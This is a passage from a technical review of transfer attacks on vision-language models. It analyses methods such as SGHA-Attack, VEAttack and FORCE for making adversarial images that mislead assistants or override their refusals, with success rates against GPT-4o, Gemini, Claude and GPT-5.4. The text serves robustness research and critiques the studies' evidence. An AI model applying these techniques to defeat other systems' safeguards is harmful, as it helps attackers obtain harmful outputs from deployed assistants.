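An adversarial image x + δ is one of those inputs, so it harms both networks equally. Now suppose the attacker adds a perturbation δ to the features instead. The first network's output changes by w · δ, while the second network's changes by

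$$\tilde{w} \cdot \delta = w \cdot (Q\delta)$$

The effects are equal only if w · (Qδ) = w · δ. Gupta and colleagues write this condition as wᵀQ = wᵀ, which is what the attacker needs if every possible perturbation is to transfer. For one given perturbation, the equality has to hold only along that perturbation. For example, let

$$w = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

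Here wᵀQ is (1, 5), which differs from wᵀ, but δ = (1, 0) still changes both outputs by 1, so it transfers perfectly. The perturbation (0, 1) has no effect on the first network but changes the second network's output by 5.

### How much survives a random rotation

To estimate how often a perturbation would transfer by luck, Gupta and colleagues take Q to be a random rotation, possibly with a reflection. They limit the length of the perturbation, so the attacker's best choice points along w. The transfer ratio R is the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first:

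$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\lVert w \rVert^2} = \cos\theta$$

θ is the angle between w and its rotated version. A rotation of 60 degrees preserves half the effect, a rotation of 90 degrees preserves none, and a larger one reverses it. If this best perturbation keeps its full effect, so does every other perturbation, because R equals 1 only if the rotation leaves w unchanged.

A random rotation sends w in a random direction, so R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length one. Its average is zero, since helpful and harmful directions are equally likely, and its variance is 1/H. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is approximately

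$$\mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For H = 4096, a common width for language models, this is √(2/12,868), or about 0.0125. On average, the perturbation keeps about one eightieth of its effect, and half the time that effect is in the wrong direction.

Gupta and colleagues say that the harm falls exponentially as H grows, but their formula gives a much slower decline, in which quadrupling the number of features only halves the average ratio. The chance of a large ratio does fall exponentially. The probability that |R| reaches t is at most 2·exp(−(H − 1)t²/2), which is less than three in a billion for H = 4096 and t = 0.1.

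The perturbation fails because it is in the wrong coordinates. Adding Q⁻¹δ to the second network's features would restore the full effect, since w · (QQ⁻¹δ) = w · δ. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether this works between real models. For each word, they found the direction in a model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They then used some of the words to fit a single rotation between two models, and used that rotation to map the directions for other words from one model to the other.

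In one test, researchers took the direction between two objects, such as from "dog" to "elephant", in one of four language models, three of which had been trained only on text. They rotated this direction and added it to Qwen3-VL-2B's activations for one half of a picture. The model reported the new object in that half alone in 92% of tests, and never did so when the rotation had been fitted on shuffled word pairs.

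This supports the view that mismatched coordinates block the transfer of activation changes, and that a rotation is a reasonable but inexact approximation to the mismatch. Between language models and image classifiers trained without text, a rotated direction had only 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own direction. Murphy and Brostow also used directions for ordinary concepts, and a perturbation fitted to one model's weaknesses may carry over less well even with the right rotation.

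Rotations also have some theoretical support. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove that certain self-supervised models trained on different modalities reach the same solution up to a rotation, provided that the modalities depict the same world and the training pairs relate the same states of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that continued convergence might eventually allow a single activation perturbation to work on many models. Convergence up to a rotation would not be enough, because the attacker would still have to work out the rotation for each target.

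### The experiments

Gupta and colleagues first trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights. They used some of these networks as surrogates to compute a single perturbation for 20 images of one class, and counted an attempt as successful if the network under attack assigned the image to a chosen second class. Pixel perturbations worked about as well on the other networks as on the surrogates, or slightly worse. Activation perturbations worked on the surrogates but almost never transferred, except occasionally at the first layer. Using up to seven surrogates did not help.

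The contrast is clear, but this is an easy test for pixel attacks because all ten networks had the same design and training data, and the perturbation budgets were large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest budget, 0.25, is about 64/255, eight times the 8/255 used in many of the earlier tests.

To make language models comply with harmful requests, the researchers used soft prompts, which are learned vectors placed before the text of a request. Unlike words, these vectors can take any value, so they act directly on the model's representations. Another model rated how helpful and harmful the replies were. The researchers tested eight models in three groups, each made up of models of the same width. Soft prompts often worked on the model they were computed for but rarely raised the ratings of other models' replies. Success varied a lot between random starts even on the original model,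 which makes the failures to transfer somewhat harder to interpret.

Transfer became consistent when the researchers repeated the test on 13 models saved during further training of a single Llama model. In the theorem's terms, Q is close to the identity for such models, so little of the perturbation is lost. The average cosine similarity between two models' features for the same text was above 0.9 for every pair of these models, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

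Some pairs of independent models nevertheless had CKA scores as high as 0.99, as would be expected if they arranged texts in the same way but used different coordinates. However, the comparison used only 100 texts for models with thousands of features, and Gröger and colleagues found that CKA is inflated under these conditions. The formula Gupta and colleagues print also omits the usual centring step, so a large average shared by all the feature vectors raises the score further. The high CKA scores are therefore poor evidence that the models arrange texts in the same way, although the low cosines are good evidence that their coordinates differ.

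The third experiment used 16 adapter-based vision-language models and no images. The researchers computed a text suffix on two models at a time and tried it on the other 14, again to make them comply with harmful requests. The success rate of a single attack ranged from 0 to 100% across its targets. It seemed higher when the target had the same language model as the models used to compute the suffix, while sharing a vision encoder made little difference. This shows that text attacks can transfer between such assistants, but it is weaker evidence about why image attacks fail, because text and images differ in more than whether they count as input. For example, a suffix must consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which may keep the attack from fitting one model too closely.

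Finally, Gupta and colleagues perturbed the visual tokens that come out of the projector. These perturbations transferred to other assistants, even though they are representation-space attacks. The paper's abstract attributes this to sufficiently similar features after the projector, but in the paper's measurements, no pair of models had similar features there. Features were similar only in the language model's final layer, and only between assistants built on the same language model. More plausibly, related language models process a given input vector in similar ways, whatever vectors their own projectors usually produce. Either way, someone who can only upload a picture cannot use this attack, because it changes vectors after the projector.

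### Why attacks on middle layers can still transfer

Attacks on middle layers need not transfer as badly as activation perturbations do, because the attacker gives the target an ordinary image, and the target computes features from it in its own coordinates. If the image moves the surrogate's features by Δ, it moves those of the second network in the theorem by Q⁻¹Δ, which has exactly the same effect on the output.

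The same algebra shows which objectives have the same value in both networks. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it doesn't change the distance that NRDM maximises or the dot product that ILA maximises. If Q also stretches some directions, these values change, and the largest feature change in the surrogate need not be the largest in the target. FIA and NAA instead weight each feature by the gradient of the correct class's score. When the features change by Q⁻¹, the gradients change by Qᵀ, so the weighted sum stays the same for any invertible Q. This may have helped FIA and NAA beat ILA on Inception-v3 and ViT in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, particularly if distances differ between networks as much as You and colleagues found. This is a conjecture, because real networks differ by more than a change of coordinates.

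The theorem implies that every pixel attack transfers perfectly, so it does not predict that intermediate-layer attacks transfer better than output-level ones. In practice, the plain iterative attack often fails on other networks. Real classifiers may agree on most photographs, but they respond differently to perturbed ones, and the theorem assumes they do not. The theorem is therefore consistent with intermediate-layer attacks transferring, but only experiments can show whether they do.

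### Whether an image acts like a change to the activations

Gupta and colleagues' explanation for the two earlier failures to transfer image jailbreaks also depends on their claim that an image in effect perturbs the language model's activations. In LLaVA's design, with encoder g and projector W, changing an image X by δ shifts the visual tokens by

$$W \cdot g(X + \delta) - W \cdot g(X)$$

The language model receives this shift as a continuous vector, much like a soft prompt. But to attack another assistant, the attacker must submit the image, and that assistant's encoder and projector compute a new shift from it. The theorem covers adding the same vector to both networks, so it does not apply directly. A classifier's later layers also receive a shifted vector when the pixels change, and pixel attacks on classifiers often transfer. The comparison with activations therefore cannot explain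 the failures to transfer without some further difference between the assistants.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the projectors. Their measurements fit this, since features after the projector were dissimilar even when two assistants shared a language model. But dissimilar features need not block an attack. If two assistants have the same encoder, an adversarial image changes the encoder's features identically in both, and each projector has learned to convey what those features depict to its own language model. A change that makes a dog look like an aeroplane should therefore mislead both assistants. Overcoming a refusal is different, because a change computed for that purpose through one projector and language model may depend on details of that pair. If this reasoning is right, the explanation suits image jailbreaks better than misreading attacks.

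The theory does not cover all image jailbreaks. In an appendix, Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that some image attacks on vision-language models transfer. These attacks put meaningful content into the picture, provoke generally toxic text, or aim at a particular output, whereas the attacks that failed to transfer sought a single image that would override refusals for any request. The researchers say it is unclear which difference matters. The failures also have competing explanations, such as a loss that changes too sharply around the adversarial image.

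The paper tested only adapter-based vision-language models. It suggests that image jailbreaks also failed to transfer between the early-fusion Chameleon models because those models represent images too differently from one another, but it did not measure this. The Chameleon models have no projector, so mismatched projectors cannot be the cause of that failure.

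## Experiments that make vision-language models misread an image

An attacker can compute a misreading attack using only a public vision encoder, usually a version of CLIP, without access to the target's language model. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounding-Driven Attack* that the picture must then mislead the target's encoder, and the false features must still change the answer after passing through the projector and the language model. If the target uses the same public encoder, the attacker has white-box access to it, and the only uncertainty is whether the false features will change the answer. Published results often mix such targets with targets that use a different encoder.

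All of these are intermediate-layer attacks on the assistant as a whole, because the assistant processes the encoder's features further to produce a reply. The attacks differ in whether the objective uses the encoder's final summary of the image or the more detailed features from which the encoder computes that summary.

### Matching the final embedding

CLIP summarises an image as a single vector, its embedding, which lies close to the embedding of a fitting caption. AttackVLM, the usual baseline, works on this vector. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, paired each ImageNet photograph with an unrelated caption and used an image generator to draw the caption. They then altered the photograph so that its embedding approached that of the drawing:

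$$\max_{x'} \; f(x') \cdot f(x_c)$$

Here f gives the surrogate's embedding, scaled to length one, and x_c is the drawing. The budget was 8/255. Zhao and colleagues also tried replacing f(x_c) with the embedding of the caption itself. This worked much better on the surrogate. With one CLIP model, it raised the similarity between image and caption from 0.14 to 0.57, compared with 0.30 for matching the drawing. But matching the drawing worked better on all six target models. They suspect that matching the caption overfits the surrogate, much as output-level attacks do on classifiers.

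They asked each target what the image showed, then used five CLIP text encoders to measure how similar the reply was to the attacker's caption. The table gives the average score.

| Target | Clean photograph | After matching the drawing |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.450 | 0.755 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.700 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.452 | 0.543 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.522 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.476 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.400 |

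The attack clearly changed how BLIP and UniDiffuser described images, but it had almost no effect on LLaVA or Img2Prompt. The LLaVA score rose to 0.542 only after the attacker also queried LLaVA repeatedly and adjusted the image, so that result does not come from a pure transfer attack.

### What a caption-similarity score measures

Replies to clean photographs already score about 0.4 against the attacker's unrelated caption, so only the rise above that level is informative. The scale also differs between models. *SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports both similarity scores and a targeted success rate, the share of images for which GPT-4 judged that the reply matched the attacker's caption. In its tests, a similarity score of about 0.635 corresponded to a success rate of 52% on UniDiffuser and 96% on MiniGPT-4, possibly because MiniGPT-4 writes longer replies, which resemble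 a short caption less even when they describe the same scene.

A high score means the model described roughly the scene the attacker chose. It is not evidence about jailbreaks, because the model was asked only a harmless question and had nothing to refuse. Wang and colleagues mention jailbreaking in their introduction as one danger of adversarial images, but their experiments test only descriptions.

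Misreading can be dangerous without a jailbreak, for example in medicine, but showing this requires a different measure, such as the rate of misdiagnosis. Zhang and colleagues altered 100 chest X-rays, spread evenly over four diagnoses, and GPT-4.1 misdiagnosed 61% of them. Random guessing among the four would be wrong 75% of the time. The researchers do not report GPT-4.1's error rate on the unaltered X-rays, so it is unclear how many of the errors the attack caused.

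### Aligning features at several depths

SGHA-Attack applies the main idea of feature-level attacks on classifiers to vision-language models. Wang and colleagues argue that AttackVLM and its successors overfit because they target a single reference image and match only the encoder's final embedding, ignoring the earlier layers where the encoder builds up the image's meaning.

The encoders they attack are transformers, which carry one feature vector for each patch of the picture and an extra one, the class token, that gathers information about the whole. SGHA-Attack draws several pictures of the attacker's caption, keeps those that fit it best and averages their features. At each of several layers, it then brings both kinds of feature in the altered photograph closer to these averages:

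$$\min_{x'} \sum_l \left[ \lambda_{1} \, D\left(c_l(x'), \hat{c}_l\right) + \lambda_{2} \, D\left(\bar{p}_l(x'), \hat{p}_l\right) \right]$$

In this formula, c_l is the class token at layer l and p̄_l is the average of the patch features at that layer. Hats mark the values for the reference pictures, and D is one minus the cosine similarity. The class token carries the global meaning, such as "a kitchen", while the patch features add parts and textures. Averaging the patches discards their positions, so objects in the photograph do not have to be in the same places as in the reference pictures. Wang and colleagues expect this to help when the target model divides the image into patches of a different size or crops it first.

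The full attack also matches the final embedding to the caption and the reference pictures, and another term aligns the class token at intermediate layers with features from CLIP's text encoder. The researchers tested these parts separately on three models, using 1,000 images and a budget of 8/255. The figures are targeted success rates in per cent.

| Objective | UniDiffuser | BLIP-2 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
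| Caption, final embedding only | 48.2 | 70.6 | 27.6 |
| Adding reference pictures, final embedding | 83.2 | 83.3 | 66.1 |
| Adding intermediate visual features | 84.9 | 92.3 | 92.9 |
| Adding intermediate text alignment | 78.2 | 83.3 | 62.6 |
| Adding reference pictures and intermediate visual features | 88.8 | 95.7 | 96.2 |
| Everything | 89.4 | 94.7 | 96.4 |

The jump on LLaVA from 27.6% to 92.9% overstates the value of the intermediate layers, because the visual term also adds reference pictures, which alone raise the rate to 66.1%. It is fairer to compare the attack that uses reference pictures only at the final embedding with the one that also uses them at intermediate layers. The difference is 30 points on LLaVA, 12 on BLIP-2 and 6 on UniDiffuser. The text term adds almost nothing once the other terms are in place.

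Even the 30 points may come from patch features rather than depth, because the intermediate term is the only one that uses them and the ablation does not separate them from the class token. On UniDiffuser, using several layers together worked better than using any single layer, and layers spread over the second half of the encoder worked better than the last few consecutive layers. This is some evidence that depth matters, but UniDiffuser is the model on which the intermediate term helped least.

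### Open targets and their encoders

Wang and colleagues compared the full attack with AttackVLM's picture matching on six open models. The figures are again targeted success rates in per cent.

| Target | Vision encoder | AttackVLM | SGHA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 72.1 | 89.4 |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 82.8 | 94.7 |
| InstructBLIP | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 84.0 | 95.7 |
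| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 81.0 | 95.6 |
| LLaVA | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 61.0 | 96.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | CLIP ViT-L/14, higher resolution | 15.6 | 73.4 |

Most of these attacks probably used the target's own encoder as the surrogate, although the paper calls them black-box. Wang and colleagues do not state which surrogate they used for each open target, but they give separate layer choices for encoders of three sizes, the same three that appear in the table. They also checked the choices for the two larger sizes on BLIP-2 and LLaVA, which contain encoders of those sizes. A matching surrogate would also explain why AttackVLM barely changed LLaVA's descriptions in 2023 but reached the attacker's caption 61% of the time here.

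If so, the table mostly shows that changes to an encoder's features still have an effect when the projector and language model are different. It provides little evidence about transfer between encoders. LLaVA-NeXT may be a partial exception, depending on which version of CLIP the attackers used.

### Commercial targets

The tests on commercial models are better evidence of transfer, because the attackers did not know the targets' encoders. Wang and colleagues used three CLIP encoders together as surrogates and added their objective to M-Attack, which matches final embeddings while randomly cropping and resizing the image. This provides the kind of comparison with an augmented baseline that the classifier benchmarks showed was needed. They used 100 image-caption pairs. The figures are targeted success rates in per cent.

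| Attack and budget | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, 8/255 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| SGHA-Attack, 8/255 | 20 | 8 | 3 |
| M-Attack, 16/255 | 47 | 45 | 7 |
| SGHA-Attack, 16/255 | 79 | 67 | 26 |

At 16/255, SGHA-Attack's lead of 19 to 32 points is too large to be chance, even with only 100 pairs. At 8/255, only the lead on GPT-4o is clear. Both attacks scored the same on a standard measure of structural similarity to the original image, so the gain did not require more visible noise. The researchers added all the components together and did not repeat the ablation on these models. On LLaVA, reference pictures at the final embedding accounted for a large part of the gain, and they could here too.

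### Purified images

SGHA-Attack had a higher targeted success rate than AttackVLM under every defence Wang and colleagues tried, and they describe it as robust to image preprocessing and purification. However, the strongest defences removed most of the attacker's control. JPEG compression lowered the targeted success rate on LLaVA from 96.4% to 38.1%, and the purifier DiffPure lowered it to 11.9%. Across the six open models, the rate after DiffPure ranged from 3.8% to 27.2%. The attack was not designed to evade the defences, so an adaptive attack might do better.

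DiffPure was less effective at restoring a correct description. GPT-4 still counted 37.4% of LLaVA's replies to purified images as successful deceptions, whether or not they matched the attacker's caption. Purification may itself cause some of these errors by blurring details, and the researchers report no rate for purified clean images.

### Disturbing the patches alone

VEAttack separates the patch features from the class token. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, altered the image so that its patch features at the end of the encoder pointed as far as possible from their original direction:

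$$\min_{x'} \; \cos\left(g(x'),\, g(x)\right)$$

Here g(x) stands for all the patch features of the image. The objective contains no caption, question or target class, so the attacker can use one altered image against any task.

With a budget of 4/255, the average CIDEr score for captions on COCO fell from 104.8 to 5.8, a drop of 94.5%. Average accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, fell from 33.3% to 8.1%, a relative drop of 75.7%. On VQAv2, which asks more general questions, accuracy fell from 66.2% to 36.3%, a relative drop of 45%. A model can often guess the answers to these general questions from their wording, which it can't do when asked what a sign says.

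These figures are averages over two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, all of which use the CLIP encoder under attack, so they do not measure transfer between encoders. Mei and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the attack "gray-box" because the attacker has the target's encoder but not its language model.

Their comparison of objectives does, however, show how much the patches matter. On the smaller LLaVA-1.5, whose caption score on clean images is 115.5, disturbing only the class token lowered the score to 25.5, disturbing both lowered it to 10.5, and disturbing only the patches lowered it to 7.1. The projector passes the patch features to the language model, so an attack on the class token affects the reply only to the extent that it also changes the patches. This may also explain SGHA-Attack's large gain on LLaVA, since AttackVLM's objective ignores the patches.

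Mei and colleagues also prove that a linear projector cannot cancel the disturbance. If the patch features change by ΔZ and the projector is a matrix W, then

$$\lVert W \, \Delta Z \rVert \;\geq\; \sigma_{\min}(W) \, \lVert \Delta Z \rVert$$

where σ_min(W) is the smallest factor by which W stretches any direction. They measured about 0.6 for LLaVA-1.5, so a change of length 10 reaches the language model with a length of at least 6. The bound fits LLaVA-1.5 only loosely, because its projector has two layers with a nonlinear step between them. It also concerns only the size of the change. Whether the change misleads the language model is a matter for experiment.

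### From one encoder to another

When Mei and colleagues tested targets with other encoders, they raised the perturbation budget to 16/255. Images made on CLIP lowered MiniGPT-4's caption score from 96.7 to 55.2, but mPLUG-Owl2's only from 132.3 to 124.9 and Qwen-VL's from 138.5 to 131.2. The two smaller drops are doubtful because the researchers measured clean scores on the full collection and attacked scores on a random 500 images, and in some of their other transfer tests the attacked score was higher than the clean one.

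Adversarial images transferred much better when they were made on surrogates trained to resist attacks. Images made on FARE, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on adversarial images, lowered MiniGPT-4's score to 8.9, mPLUG-Owl2's to 88.0 and Qwen-VL's to 101.4. Mei and colleagues found that attacking FARE also strongly changed ordinary CLIP's features, but attacking CLIP hardly changed FARE's. They argue that superficial noise doesn't affect a robust encoder, so an attack on it can only use changes that disturb meaning in many encoders. Robust surrogates also helped in the classifier benchmarks, and in both cases the choice of surrogate mattered at least as much as the choice of layer.

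Zhang and colleagues examined the mismatch between encoders more directly by marking the fifth of each picture's patches that mattered most to each model. The sets for LLaVA and its own CLIP encoder overlapped by 0.112, measured as the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. Two random fifths would overlap by 0.111, so the encoder's attention predicted which patches LLaVA used about as well as chance. Patches selected for their relevance to a caption of the picture overlapped more with LLaVA's, at 0.223.

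The Grounding-Driven Attack concentrates on the parts of the picture that a caption mentions. It pushes the picture's embedding away from those of the caption and the original image, and also disturbs the patches that correspond to each noun. An attack counted as successful if a judge model rated the target model's new description as not fitting the original picture. With CLIP ViT-L/14 as the surrogate, the success rate was 99.8% on OpenFlamingo and 55.4% on LLaVA, both of which use that encoder. It was between 33% and 41% on BLIP-2, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL, which use other encoders.

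Some of these successes are probably the judge's errors. Under the weakest attack in the comparison, LLaVA's captions were as similar to the original pictures as they were without an attack, yet the judge still rejected 17.6% of those captions. Zhang and colleagues give no rejection rate for clean images, but it may be only slightly lower.

This affects how to read their most useful experiment, in which they kept LLaVA as the target and changed only the surrogate:

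| Surrogate | Success rate on LLaVA (%) |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (LLaVA's own type) | 55.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 36.6 |
| SigLIP | 34.2 |
| DINOv2 | 19.6 |

SigLIP, like CLIP, learns from captioned pictures, and it transferred about as well as a smaller CLIP. DINOv2 learns from pictures alone, and its result of 19.6% is hardly distinguishable from no effect. An attack can therefore transfer between different encoders, but it seems to help if both learned to match pictures with language.

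The noun-by-noun patch term added 4.6 points on LLaVA, 1.2 on Qwen2.5-VL and 6.7 on InternVL3. These gains are modest for a feature-level component, although the attack already disturbed the patches somewhat without it. Concentrating the noise on the captioned regions added another 6 to 8 points, but that comparison is not quite fair, because the concentrated attack's budget of 8/255 is an average over the picture, while the version without concentration could change no pixel by more than 8/255. An attacker who spread half of the total evenly and put the other half into a quarter of the picture could change pixels there by 20/255.

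Against commercial models, using more surrogates made a much larger difference than either component. The attack succeeded on GPT-4o 16.6% of the time with one surrogate and 80.0% with three CLIP encoders and random resizing. With the same additions, it succeeded 81.7% of the time on the newer GPT-5.4, compared with 53.3% for an attack that only pushes features away from their original values.

### Why false descriptions carry over

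Three of the models targeted in the SGHA-Attack tests allow a nearly controlled comparison. BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 have the same EVA-CLIP encoder, but BLIP-2 has a different language model from the other two, and the connection between encoder and language model also varies. SGHA-Attack's targeted success rates on the three models were within one percentage point of each other, and AttackVLM's were within three. M-Attack's were only 8% to 10%. Success rates therefore varied widely between attacks but hardly changed with the components after the encoder.

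This supports the earlier argument that false features can pass through different projectors because each projector has learned to convey what the encoder's features depict. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, LLaVA-NeXT described a photograph of a salamander as laptop computers, presumably because its language model received the false features as ordinary visual content.

Causing the encoder to misidentify an object does not normally remove a refusal, so an image jailbreak cannot rely on that alone. Some of the image attacks that Gupta and colleagues listed as exceptions put meaningful content into the picture, and these may transfer for the same reason that false descriptions do.

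The lower success rates on Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL suggest that misreading attacks will become harder as fewer assistants share a public encoder. However, this may not be reliable protection, because attackers used only three public CLIP models to mislead GPT-5.4, whose encoder they had never seen.

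## Experiments on carrying image jailbreaks between models

Researchers have tested the transfer of image jailbreaks separately from that of misreading attacks because only jailbreaks must overcome a refusal. A large study from 2024 found almost no transfer, and a smaller study of early-fusion models found the same. Later work reports some transfer, including work that uses a method called FORCE to test whether controlling intermediate layers helps.

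### Forty open models

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 open models, 18 of which they built. Most belong to Prismatic, a family of adapter-based models that pairs a few vision encoders with many language models, so the researchers could change one component at a time.

Their output-level attack searched for a single image that would make a model answer a whole set of harmful requests, and the researchers then tried the image on other requests. Claude 3 Opus rated each reply from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to someone with bad intentions). The researchers rescaled these ratings to 0–100%, so their percentages are average ratings, not shares of successful attempts. They also rated replies to the starting image, so a model that already complied did not count as a success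 for the attack.

The researchers first attacked 30 models one at a time. Each image always worked on the model it was made for, and took about as long to compute whether or not the language model had received safety tuning. It had little or no effect on any other model, even one that shared the attacked model's encoder or language model. Misreading attacks, by contrast, usually rely on a shared encoder to transfer.

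Next they computed one image on eight models at once, for three different groups of eight. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. With classifiers, using several surrogate models usually helps an attack transfer because the image has to exploit something they have in common. Here the search took about as many steps for eight models as for one, which suggests that the image could exploit each model separately.

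Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that an image simply gives the attacker too much freedom. Their images had 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each, and each value could take 256 levels. The number of possible images is

$$256^{\,512 \times 512 \times 3} \approx 10^{1{,}900{,}000}$$

A text attack that chooses 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has only about 10¹⁰⁴ possibilities, and such attacks sometimes transfer between language models. If this explanation is right, adding surrogate models constrains the image far too little, and restricting the image directly should improve transfer more.

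### Near-copies of the target

The researchers then tested transfer between models that differed in one detail of training, where it should be easiest. Four models started with the same encoder, language model and untrained projector. One was trained on a single dataset, and the rest on that dataset plus others. An image computed on the single-dataset model raised the other three models' ratings from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model.

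Another test tried the image on later versions of the attacked model. The attacked version had completed one pass through its training data. The image's effect weakened as training continued, and after three passes the model's rating was about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack.

A third change blocked transfer completely. The attacked model's projector and language model were trained together from the start, while the target's projector was first trained alone. Although the two models began with identical components, neither the image computed on the attacked model nor one computed on eight similar models transferred. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the way image features enter the language model is critical. This fits Gupta and colleagues' view that differences between projectors block transfer.

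For the remaining targets, an image computed on two very similar models worked better than an image computed on one, and using eight brought the rating close to its maximum. Strong transfer is therefore possible, but it took eight near-copies of the target, which an attacker is unlikely to have for a company's private model. The risk may be greater for products built by lightly retraining a public model, because similar models may also be public.

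Schaeffer and colleagues used an attack objective based only on the model's output, and they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks. Their study therefore shows that a plain output-level attack transfers badly, but they do not claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible. Output-level attacks also transfer badly between classifiers, though they usually succeed there at least some of the time.

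### Chameleon

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, ran a similar test on Chameleon, an early-fusion model. Chameleon converts each picture into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which prevents gradients from reaching the pixels. The researchers trained a small network to approximate this conversion and used its gradients to compute their images. They counted an attempt as successful if a judge model classified the reply as unsafe.

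A single jailbreak image succeeded on 72.5% of 80 requests to Chameleon-7B, compared with 2.5% without an attack. It never succeeded on the larger Chameleon-30B. On LLaVA-1.6, it succeeded on 10.0% of requests, compared with 8.8% without an attack, a difference of one request.

The 72.5% probably overstates the attack's success even on Chameleon itself. In a related test with a separate image for each request, the same approximation gave a success rate of 70.0%, but the rate fell to zero when Chameleon processed the images normally. Images that fail on Chameleon under normal processing are unlikely to work on other models. A second approximation allows a fairer test, because its images still succeeded 47.5% of the time under normal processing. These did not transfer either, and the success rates on the other two models were again 0% and 10.0%.

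Chameleon-30B was a difficult target because it refused 98.8% of the requests even without an attack. Rando and colleagues found that the Chameleon models often refuse harmless requests too. LLaVA-1.6 was an easier target, and a text suffix computed on Chameleon-7B raised its jailbreak success rate from 8.8% to 41.3%. Attacks could therefore transfer from Chameleon-7B to LLaVA-1.6, but the image attacks did not.

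### Sharp and flat losses

Work on classifiers offers another explanation for failed transfer. An attack may end at an image where the surrogate's loss is low but rises steeply in every direction. *LGV* (2022) argues that a target behaves like a slightly shifted surrogate, so an attack should transfer better if the loss around it is flat, meaning small changes to the image hardly affect the loss.

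Suppose, for example, that an attack's loss on the target is ks², where s is the displacement between the two models and k measures sharpness. If s = 0.1, an attack with a sharp loss (k = 100) has a loss of 1 on the target, while one with a flat loss (k = 1) has a loss of 0.01. Both attacks have zero loss on the surrogate, but only the second is likely to work on the target.

Experiments on classifiers support this. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) found that searching for flat regions improved transfer, but offered no theory to explain why. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024), the paper behind the MEF attack in the 2026 classifier review, measured how much the surrogate's loss varied around adversarial images. The rank correlation between this variation and transfer was −0.92 for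 ResNet-50 and −1 for Inception-v3, where −1 means less variation always went with better transfer.

Flatness alone does not ensure that an attack transfers. *LGV* points out that the loss is flattest where the gradient vanishes, which leaves an attack no gradient to follow. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) describes images that appear to lie in a flat region but still overfit the surrogate. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) proves a bound on how badly an attack can transfer, which depends on both flatness and how much the surrogate and target models differ.

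In the illustration, flatness helps as long as s is small. Schaeffer and colleagues' result with near-identical models is consistent with this: the image gradually lost its effect as further training moved the target away from the surrogate. Two independently built assistants may be so far apart that even a very flat attack fails.

### What FORCE found inside the surrogate

In *FORCE*, Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025; presented at CVPR 2026) applied the idea of sharpness to image jailbreaks. They first examined images produced by a standard iterative output-level attack on their surrogate, LLaVA-1.5. The loss was almost zero at the finished image, but a small change to the pixels in the worst direction, or a tiny change to the model's weights, made the attack fail.

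To find the source of this fragility, Lin and colleagues blended the features of a jailbreak image with those of an ordinary image at one layer and let the later layers process the result. The attack still worked at the 31st layer when 40% of the blend came from the ordinary image, but at the 11th it failed once that share exceeded about 10%. When they blended two jailbreak images instead, every blend worked at late layers but not at early ones. They infer that the attack relies on features in the early layers that are specific to the surrogate.

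This reverses the usual account of classifiers, in which networks share their early features and the last layers cause overfitting. The two accounts need not conflict, because the layers here appear to belong to the language model rather than a vision network. But the blending test does not show that the early features are specific to one model. Blending near the output almost amounts to combining two finished answers, so the stronger one can survive, whereas an early blend still has to pass through many nonlinear steps. Ordinary behaviour might show the same pattern. Lin and colleagues also found the pattern in a second model, InstructBLIP, but this does not show that the two models' features differ.

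They also split the images into ten frequency bands, from broad shapes to fine detail, and removed one band at a time. Midway through the search, the attack depended mostly on low frequencies. Later it relied increasingly on high ones, until removing a single high band made it fail. Fine detail seems to be an easy way to lower the loss, since an attack restricted to the upper half of the frequencies eventually reached a much lower loss than one restricted to the lower half. TAP's smoothness term addressed a similar problem in classifiers in 2018.

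FORCE, short for Feature Over-Reliance Correction, keeps the output-level objective and adds a correction for each problem. The layer term favours images whose early-layer features can change considerably while the jailbreak still works. The frequency term weakens fine detail when the attack depends on it too much. FORCE uses features to keep an output-level attack from overfitting, so it is not an intermediate-layer attack in the same sense as ILA or FIA, whose main objective is to change the features. It is still the most direct test of whether controlling intermediate layers helps an image jailbreak transfer.

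### How much the layer term contributes

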